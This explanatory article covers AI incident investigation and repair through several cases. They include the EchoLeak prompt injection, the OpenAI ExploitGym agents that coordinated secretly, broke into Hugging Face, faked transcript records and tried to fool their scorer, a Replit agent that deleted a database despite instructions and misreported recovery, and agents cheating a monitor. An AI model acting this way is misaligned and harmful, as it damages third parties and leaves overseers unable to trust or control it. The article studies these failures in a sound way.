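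Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's emails and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would follow them and reveal private information. The malicious email was a contextual factor. The scaffolding's failure to filter the email or block the reply was a system factor. The cognitive error is uncertain, because the model may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or distinguished the two and complied anyway. A log of the email and the reply would look the same in both cases. The reasoning trace might show which happened, but Microsoft's public notices didn't include one.

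### How agents under test broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the open internet. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and copied private data and code.

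OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered the same incident and appeared the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The agents could install software from a store inside OpenAI's network, and discovered that they could also use the store to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards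 for the test.

### How the investigators worked through the transcripts

OpenAI had records of its network, test runs and training runs. The independent team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which contained each agent's actions and unedited reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. It could not question the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

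How much of the incident the transcripts covered depended heavily on how they were chosen. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The independent team checked this set for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, and found the agent for only three of the messages. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then searched simply for agents that had used the message board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

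To check the larger collection, the team drew 100 messages at random. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely agent or an agent's script. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. If the true share were 95 per cent, about 4 per cent of such samples would contain at least 99 traceable messages, so the sample supports their estimate, although "well over" may be slightly too confident.

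The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not the time of each action. The team had to estimate those times from clock times that happened to appear in the text an agent received, such as a web server's reply. Ezell and colleagues had recommended keeping timestamps, among other basic records.

No team could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave most of the work to other AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran twelve searches through the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or attacking Hugging Face. The model picked out relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Further agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, then wrote summaries. The investigators checked selected passages themselves. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credit and produced more than a thousand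 pages.

Wijk and colleagues call their AI analysts "often-unreliable". One overlooked much of the data behind a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one summary didn't make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no case in which it lied to them, but doubted they would have detected one.

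The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained records in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another or had altered the result. The team learned of this only during its third visit, when it had the larger collection. All the fakes it found were small and obvious tests. More thorough fakes would have been harder to find, and the search for tampering missed some known cases, including one by the agent that started the message board. An agent's transcript can therefore be weaker evidence than a written program's logs, because the program normally cannot work out that someone will read them.

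### What the reports conclude about motive

OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. According to its report, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune (2026) gave a similar account in July, before either report appeared. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's postmortem, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been mapping out what it could do.

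Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but conclude that most were looking for a way to fool the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They didn't submit them because they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. So they attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find records that showed how the scorer worked.

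The assumption was false. The agents had taken it from the published paper on ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

Without the reasoning traces, investigators would have seen agents attack another company, apparently to look for answers they already had. The traces explain why, and they suggest an experiment in which OpenAI could rerun the test, tell the agents that only the flag counts, and see whether they still try to break out. Neither report describes such an experiment.

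The figures behind this conclusion are less certain than the account of the incident. An AI analyst labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and could assign more than one motive to each agent.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
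| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analyst, made to name one main motive, chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully and warn that the two motives are hard to separate, since another agent's records might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. Their account is still more convincing than OpenAI's, because it explains why the agents kept going after they had the flags. The difference also affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would still leave an agent trying to fool a scorer with a reason to attack.

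The traces also contain evidence that the agents identified the attack as outside their task. One agent acknowledged this but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part. The search found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them alerted anyone. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined the attack.

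The reports also seem to disagree about the faked records. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, whereas the independent team, Wijk and colleagues, found fakes in the transcripts it received. The two reports may be describing different records. But the team assumed that a grader would have read the same transcripts, and it hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

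### Where the behaviour may have come from

Only OpenAI could examine the training. Its researchers reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training that led to the research model. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the test website offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the machine's time. The reward signal scored this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely.

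OpenAI also found that agents had occasionally exchanged messages through improvised channels during training. The overall rate stayed fairly constant in the run it examined, but more serious messages, such as those sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, became much more common. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool and that it "likely" made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents.

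This resembles the evidence about ChatGPT's goblins. The behaviour became more common during training, and OpenAI found examples in which training rewarded it. But the model was probably also becoming more capable, which alone could have made the behaviour more common. OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the faulty tasks to see whether the behaviour still appeared.

The evidence about the test conditions is stronger. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their number, they therefore appeared about 47 times as often as the others:

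(93 / 22) / (7 / 78) ≈ 47

Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave models the system prompt and scaffolding from its public products, and attempts to compromise its infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. This is close to a counterfactual test. It shows that the test conditions mattered a great deal, but not whether the prompt or the scaffolding made the difference. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary.

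### The causes in ordinary infrastructure and oversight

Many of the conditions that allowed the attack were unrelated to the weights. Agents that were meant to be isolated shared one software store and, until early July, one password for it. The store had security flaws that its developer didn't know about. OpenAI also had several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised.

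| Date | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet | Its report describes none |
| 27 June | Security software raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The store fails under heavy use, and staff find that someone has taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the store, withdraws the shared password and resumes the tests on 7 July |
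| 19 July | Security software reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stops the tests and connects them to Hugging Face the next day |

When the store failed in July, the people leading the incident response didn't know how significant the message board was. The rebuild erased the old messages, but on 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages. By then the research model had already been trained with such a board available.

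These causes are as definite as the ones in Cloudflare's postmortem. Giving each agent its own store would have stopped the agents from communicating through a shared one, whatever their reasons for wanting to. If staff had halted the tests in June and not resumed them until they understood the message board, the attack in July would not have happened. OpenAI claims that the software it now uses to monitor reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

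### How far to trust stated reasoning

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what led to the output. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful trace would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

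An investigator therefore can't rule out a cause just because the trace doesn't mention it. If an agent misbehaved after reading a malicious web page, a trace that doesn't mention the page is only weak evidence that the page wasn't the cause. This evidence comes from 2025 models, and traces from newer ones may omit more or less.

A plan that does appear in the trace is better evidence, especially in a long task. A model can use a hint without writing anything about it, but an agent that works for days has to keep track of what it has tried, and it does much of this in writing. In the Hugging Face incident, agents wrote down plans, carried them out and described them to others, so investigators could compare the agents' reasoning with their actions and messages.

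Training can make reasoning traces less useful. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide its intentions. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. In their search, they found no agent that planned to disguise its reasoning from the scorer, although many planned to disguise their actions. The traces are therefore more credible than the record of commands in this respect, but parts of them were too cryptic for the investigators to interpret.

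### Why the agent can't simply explain itself afterwards

People who use a chatbot or coding agent often ask it why it made a mistake. It usually gives a fluent answer, but the model generates that answer after the fact, from the question and whatever part of the conversation the scaffolding still supplies. It doesn't normally have a record of the internal calculations that produced the mistake, so it interprets the transcript much as an outsider would, and may produce whatever explanation people typically give in that situation.

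In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database in an app he was building, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent wrote that it had panicked. People often explain their mistakes this way, but the agent's statement is not evidence of what happened in the model. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and was able to restore it.

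In the Hugging Face transcripts, when an agent's environment crashed and reset, the agent lost its recent history, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent later found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. If asked why it had sent them, it could only have guessed from the messages themselves.

Asking another model doesn't solve the problem. When the independent team had a second AI analyst review the malicious code and its harmless-sounding description, the second analyst replied that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission. The agents themselves might have given the same justification, and their approval did not make the submission less deceptive.

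A model's explanation can still be useful as a hypothesis. If the explanation is that an ambiguous instruction caused a mistake, an engineer can reword the instruction and run the task many times to see whether the mistake becomes less frequent. The evidence comes from those runs, and it would be just as strong if a person had suggested the hypothesis.

### Who gets access to the records

The independent team saw far more than outsiders usually do, but only because OpenAI invited it. The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely followed questions METR had already published, and OpenAI requested the seventh. OpenAI also set the dates in scope and could remove any non-public information from the report. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the rest were paraphrased or omitted. Wijk and colleagues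 state that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their editing decisions.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants later investigations to also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would also need access to the training records, since they can't answer these questions from transcripts alone.

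A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates aviation accidents in the United States. By law, the board's investigators can enter accident sites, inspect relevant records and equipment, and compel witnesses to testify, and the board publishes its own findings. Airliners also carry recorders designed to survive a crash, whereas the agents at OpenAI could alter parts of their own transcripts.

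Most public records of AI incidents contain much less detail. Ezell and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely on news articles, which rarely include prompts, logs or reasoning traces. The AI Incident Database lists "distributional bias" as the cause of one chatbot's offensive remarks, which is too general to show whether the fault lay in the training text or, for instance, in the instructions given to human raters. Two crashes of the same self-driving car could likewise fall into the same category even if the car braked unexpectedly in one and misread a stop sign in the other.

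Even an investigator with legal powers can obtain only records that were kept. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a set period, and for longer when an agent handles money or has access to users' accounts.

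The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice also asked them to describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, but the EU had not yet explained how to do this analysis or which records to use.

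## What does retraining on logs fix, and what does it leave?

Developers can use logs to repair a learned component as well as to investigate its failures. Retraining on logs means training a model further on records of its own use, including its failures. This is attractive when investigators haven't found a cause, because the developer can train the model on examples of the right behaviour without knowing why it failed.

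The best argument for retraining on logs is that logs record the situations a system actually meets, though they don't cover every possible input. The mail filter learned from old mails, and perhaps very few of those came from suppliers who had just signed a contract. A year of use would add many such mails, along with others that no engineer would have thought to test.

### DAgger and the learner's own mistakes

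Logs matter even more when a system's actions affect the situations it faces next. In imitation learning, a system learns by copying an expert, such as a human driver. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from the edge. If the system drifts a little, it reaches a situation that is rare in its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

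Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how quickly such mistakes can add up. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each mistake costs at most 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε

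*T* appears squared because the learner has *T* chances to make a first mistake, and each one can make up to *T* steps wrong. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, *T*²ε is 100, so the bound allows the learner to be wrong at every step. That is pessimistic, because even if one mistake made every later step wrong, the learner would get about 37 steps wrong on average. But a test on the expert's recordings would have shown an error rate of only 1 per cent.

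Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train the learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train the learner again on the whole collection.
5. Repeat, and keep the version that does best in validation.

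After enough rounds, the bound becomes

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uT*ε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate that the best available learner could reach on the situations collected across all rounds. The number *u* is an upper limit on how much one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over afterwards. If *u* is 1, the same 100 steps and error rate of 0.01 give an expected cost of about 1, apart from the constant.

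The improvement depends on *u* staying small, which it does when the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, as a driver does by steering back to the middle of the lane. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, such as deleting a database that has no backup, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound is then no better than before. The number of training rounds the theory requires also grows roughly in proportion to *uT*.

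Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. DAgger did better than earlier methods in both games.

DAgger needs a correct answer for each situation the learner visits. A product's raw logs contain the situations but usually not the answers. If a car drifts off the road, the log contains the steering that took it there, and training a model to copy that steering would teach it to drift. Someone has to go through the log and add what the car should have done.

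### Retraining the mail filter on one invoice

Correct labels don't guarantee a good repair either. Suppose the company gives the blocked invoice the right label, genuine, and trains the filter on it with a large step size of 0.5, so that a single update is enough. The filter had given the invoice a fraud probability of 0.85, and the correct value is 0. The invoice has all four features, so the update changes the base score and every weight by the same amount:

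0.5 × (0 − 0.85) ≈ −0.42

Five terms fall by 0.42 each, and the invoice's sum drops from 1.7 to −0.41. The filter now lets the invoice through, so a regression test that resends it would pass.

Now take a spam message from an unfamiliar sender, with an attachment, sent at night. It doesn't contain the word "invoice". Its old sum was

−2.8 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 0.5

so the old filter blocked it. The update lowered four of its terms by 0.42, and the new sum is −1.19. The filter lets the spam through as well.

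The filter no longer blocks anything. All the weights are still positive, so a mail with all four features gets the highest possible sum, and that sum is now below 0. Smaller steps wouldn't have helped. Each update on the invoice lowers all five terms equally, so by the time the invoice passes, every other mail passes too.

The company could then train on the spam message with the label "fraudulent". With the same step size, this raises the base and the weights of the message's three features by 0.38 each.

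| Mail | Original sum | After training on the invoice | After also training on the spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice, all four features | 1.70 | −0.41 | 1.12 |
| Spam: unfamiliar sender, attachment, night | 0.50 | −1.19 | 0.34 |
| Fraud: "invoice", unfamiliar sender, attachment | 0.90 | −0.79 | 0.36 |

The filter blocks the spam again, but it also blocks the genuine invoice. The two mails differ only in the word "invoice", so the filter can separate them only if that word has a negative weight large enough to bring the invoice's sum below 0. Training on the pair repeatedly would eventually produce such a weight. But the word would then count in favour of every mail that contains it, including the fraudulent invoices that the company built the filter to stop.

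A new row in the written filter's supplier table would have released this supplier's mail and changed nothing else. The learned filter has no weight for a particular supplier, and more training on the same four features can't add one. The company would have to add a feature that records whether it has a contract with the sender, then retrain on the old and new mails together.

A large network can distinguish inputs much more finely, so correcting its output for one input need not change its outputs for as many others. But different inputs still share weights, and developers can't work out an update's side effects by adding up five numbers, so they have to test for them.

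### What logs leave out

A log usually records one action and its result. Staff can judge the mail that reaches them, but they never see what the filter blocks. If the company retrains on delivered mail alone, the new examples include frauds that got through but no genuine mail that was blocked, so the filter becomes stricter. If it relies on suppliers' complaints instead, it learns only about blocked invoices, and the filter becomes more lenient.

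Treating the filter's own decisions as labels would be worse. The log shows that the filter blocked the invoice, so a careless engineer might label it as fraud. The same update, with 1 as the correct value, would then raise the invoice's sum from 1.7 to 2.09, reinforcing the filter's mistake.

The company could correct for this by sampling. Suppose the filter sends a random 1 in 50 of the mails it would block to an employee, who labels them. Each labelled mail then stands for 50. If ten of the sampled mails in a month are genuine, the filter probably blocked about 500 genuine mails. Sampling takes some staff time but has few other drawbacks here, since the employee can discard the frauds. It would be much harder to justify for a driverless car, which would sometimes have to take an action that its software classifies as dangerous.

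A language model can also give many possible replies to the same prompt, so a complaint about one reply doesn't show which other reply would have been better. An expert can write a better one, or people can rank several that the model produces, but either way people have to add information that isn't in the log.

Users' ratings are an imperfect alternative, though they seem cheap to collect. Users can't always tell when an answer is wrong, and a reward based on their ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

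Serious failures are also rare in the data. If a model fails badly in 1 of 10,000 conversations, a million logged conversations contain about 100 failures. If 1 in 20 affected users complains, the developer hears of about five. Five examples among a million would barely change the weights. The developer can repeat them many times during training, but then the model may overcorrect, as the mail filter did after a single large update.

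Retraining can also reinforce a model's own habits when the examples come from earlier answers, as may have happened with OpenAI's goblins.

Finally, further training can damage skills that the new examples don't exercise, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The usual protection is to mix old examples with the new ones, as DAgger does by retraining on everything it has collected so far. This protects only the skills that the old examples cover.

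### Regressions between versions

A retrained model can be more accurate on average and still fail at tasks that the old one handled. Sijie Yan and colleagues gave these new errors the name "negative flips" in 2021. They are easy to miss because an accuracy score shows only the difference between two shares:

change in accuracy = share newly right − share newly wrong

Suppose retraining raises accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent. It may have fixed 2 per cent of requests and broken none, or fixed 7 per cent and broken 5 per cent. In the second case, 50,000 of every million requests used to work and now fail. To tell the two cases apart, engineers have to run both versions on the same requests and compare the answers one by one.

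Even retraining on identical data can cause negative flips. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, two copies of an image model that differed only in the random seed disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary photographs. The copies were about equally accurate, so replacing one with the other would correct about as many errors as it introduced. Up to about 8 per cent of the photographs could therefore change from right to wrong, though the actual share is lower because both copies were wrong in some of the disagreements.

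Fixing one fault in a language model can likewise cause another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, cite evidence that consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way when irrelevant parts of a prompt change, can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. They also asked experienced researchers for ways to train away seven kinds of failure, and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For three of the seven, none of the researchers' methods both passed this check and scored above zero.

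### How many trials it takes to show that a failure is gone

After a repair, engineers usually watch for the failure to return. If it doesn't, they can calculate how rare it must be. Suppose the failure still occurs with probability *p* in each relevant trial. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If each trial independently has a small probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is about 5 per cent when *np* is 3. So if *n* trials produce no failures, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without one. If one failure occurs, engineers need about 47,000 trials in total to make the same claim.

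Suppose the company wants to show that its repaired filter blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 genuine invoices from new suppliers. It needs 3,000 such invoices, and the thousands of other emails that arrive each week don't count. If the company takes on 20 new suppliers a month and each sends one invoice, collecting 3,000 takes more than 12 years. Sending one real invoice 3,000 times would test only that invoice. The company could write artificial test emails, but the result would then depend on how closely they resemble real ones.

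Engineers can avoid much of this testing when the repair is in written code. For example, an engineer can establish that CrowdStrike's length check works for any file by reading the check. When a repair is made by training, the number of trials limits how strongly the developer can claim that it works.

### Waymo and the school buses in Austin

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In the autumn of 2025 its cars repeatedly passed school buses in Austin, Texas, that had stopped to let children on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a bus that is showing its stop signals. The buses carry cameras that film offenders, so an organisation other than Waymo has counted the failures, which is not the case for most AI incidents.

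Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

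The priority feature had been in the cars before, and according to Waymo it caused no such behaviour until the predictions changed. This resembles the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described. Learned components often make predictions of this kind, but the recall notice doesn't specify how Waymo's predictions worked or whether the change involved training.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. The company installed new software on its cars between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. With the new software, the cars no longer put "don't get in the way" ahead of staying still for a bus with its signals on. The release also improved other behaviour around school buses, and some of those changes may have involved retraining, though the notice doesn't mention any. The main repair seems to have been a change of priorities, so the case offers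 little evidence about retraining. It does show how hard it is to confirm from failure reports that any repair has worked.

| Date | Count or event in Austin |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First event that Waymo attributes to the fault |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the new software |
| 20 November | 19 violations since the start of the school year |
| 1 December | 20 violations |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 violations, most recently on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January |
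| 25 March | A further incident |

The November count comes from a letter to Waymo from the city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), which put the rate at 1.5 violations a week. Five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", but it was too early to say, because Waymo did not finish installing the software until 17 November and some of the five cars may not have had it yet.

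At least four violations happened weeks after every affected car had the new software, which makes them harder to explain away than the earlier ones. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported the 20th citation, and Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives the January total and the four dates. Education Week (2026) puts the total at 23, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

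It is unclear whether the violations became less frequent, because the eight weeks after the district's letter included Thanksgiving and the winter holidays. The count rose by five in that time. At 1.5 a week, eight full weeks of school would bring about 12 violations, and chance alone would produce five or fewer only about 2 per cent of the time. If there were only about five weeks of school, the expected number is 7.5, and chance would produce five or fewer about 24 per cent of the time. A better estimate would require knowing how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus before and after the update.

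According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. This could be true despite the later violations, since Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations to vehicles of all kinds. A district police officer replied that about 98 per cent of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. The comparison is a little unfair, because Waymo is cited for a whole fleet, while most people own one or two cars. Still, an update to shared software ought to correct every car in the fleet at once, so repeated violations are a reason to look for another cause.

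### A wrong answer from a human expert

Investigators found a different cause for at least one violation. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident on 12 January. The Waymo car, travelling in the opposite direction to the bus, was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a remote assistance centre a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an employee in Michigan answered "No". The car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

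The November change was meant for cars that stopped and then moved off because their software calculated that they were in the way. It could not have prevented this incident if the car moved off because of the employee's answer. In a counterfactual test, investigators would replay the scene with the answer "Yes" and see whether the car stayed stopped. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

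The incident also shows that expert labels can be wrong. DAgger relies on an expert to give the right answer in situations that are difficult for the learner, but here the car requested an answer from a remote employee and received a wrong one. The NTSB does not report whether Waymo trains its software on remote employees' replies. If Waymo does, this reply would have trained the cars to treat a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms as having no active signals. The video from the bus would have supplied the correct label, but only after the event.

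Waymo's notice linked 12 citations to the original fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, seven of the district's cases were not on Waymo's list. Some may have happened after 14 November, or Waymo may not have received the citations yet. Others may have had causes that the update didn't address.

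On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports the regulator as saying that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the software. This does not match the district's figures, in which at least 19 of the first 24 violations came by 20 November. The regulator is probably counting a different set of incidents, perhaps including some in other cities.

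Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* dates the last Austin incident it describes to 25 March. By the rule of three, no citations in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November means a rate below about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. If the cars met about as many buses as before and the cameras still caught offenders, this is good evidence of improvement. But the improvement could have come from new software, better training for remote employees, different routes or some combination. Waymo mentioned "significant improvements to vehicle behaviour" without saying what they were.

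### Anthropic's automated researchers

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues is much better evidence that retraining can work when the cause of a failure is unknown. The researchers, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether AI agents could find ways to train ten known kinds of misbehaviour out of language models. These included flattery, deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents succeeded with all ten, to differing degrees.

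For each kind of failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, each measuring the failure differently. The agents could build on each other's results. They were not allowed to train on benchmark questions or to copy answers from a stronger model.

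The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the *k*th root of the product of *k* numbers. This measure penalises uneven repairs. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third has an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43 per cent. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero.

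Chen and colleagues then checked whether the repairs carried over to tests that the agents had not tried to improve.

- *Held-out benchmarks.* The agents never saw one further benchmark for each failure. The top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures.
- *Conversations.* The testing program Petri tried to provoke the failure over one, three or five turns. The repaired models did better for almost every failure and length.
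- *Larger models.* The methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.
- *General abilities.* A method was disqualified if it clearly lowered the model's score in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The check on general abilities was fairly lenient. A method failed only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the new model's score lay entirely below the old model's interval. On a 500-question test where the old model answered 70 per cent correctly, a drop of up to about 8 percentage points could pass. The check also couldn't detect damage to abilities outside those three areas, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

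Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The 28 humans had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They could not see their method's results and revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. If all 150 were equally good, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The tests on held-out benchmarks and conversations are more convincing because they show that the gains were not just luck.

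A monitoring program flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by the agents. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to mislead the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, though the monitor could have missed better-hidden cheating.

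In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. Methods were rejected if they significantly worsened any of the ten failures or made the model refuse more harmless requests. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best data set had only about 2,400 examples. The model trained on it scored 65 per cent in Petri's audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This result is weaker evidence than the tests on the small models, because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

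These agents did not work from logs of real incidents. Most of their methods used the target model's own answers, but the agents selected or corrected those answers with rules and used benchmarks to check whether a change had helped. The developer of a deployed product would have to supply the rules and the benchmarks. One benchmark would not be enough, because when Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise a single one, the repair did not carry over to other tests. A developer who turns one bad conversation into one evaluation and trains until the model passes may therefore fix little beyond what that evaluation tests.

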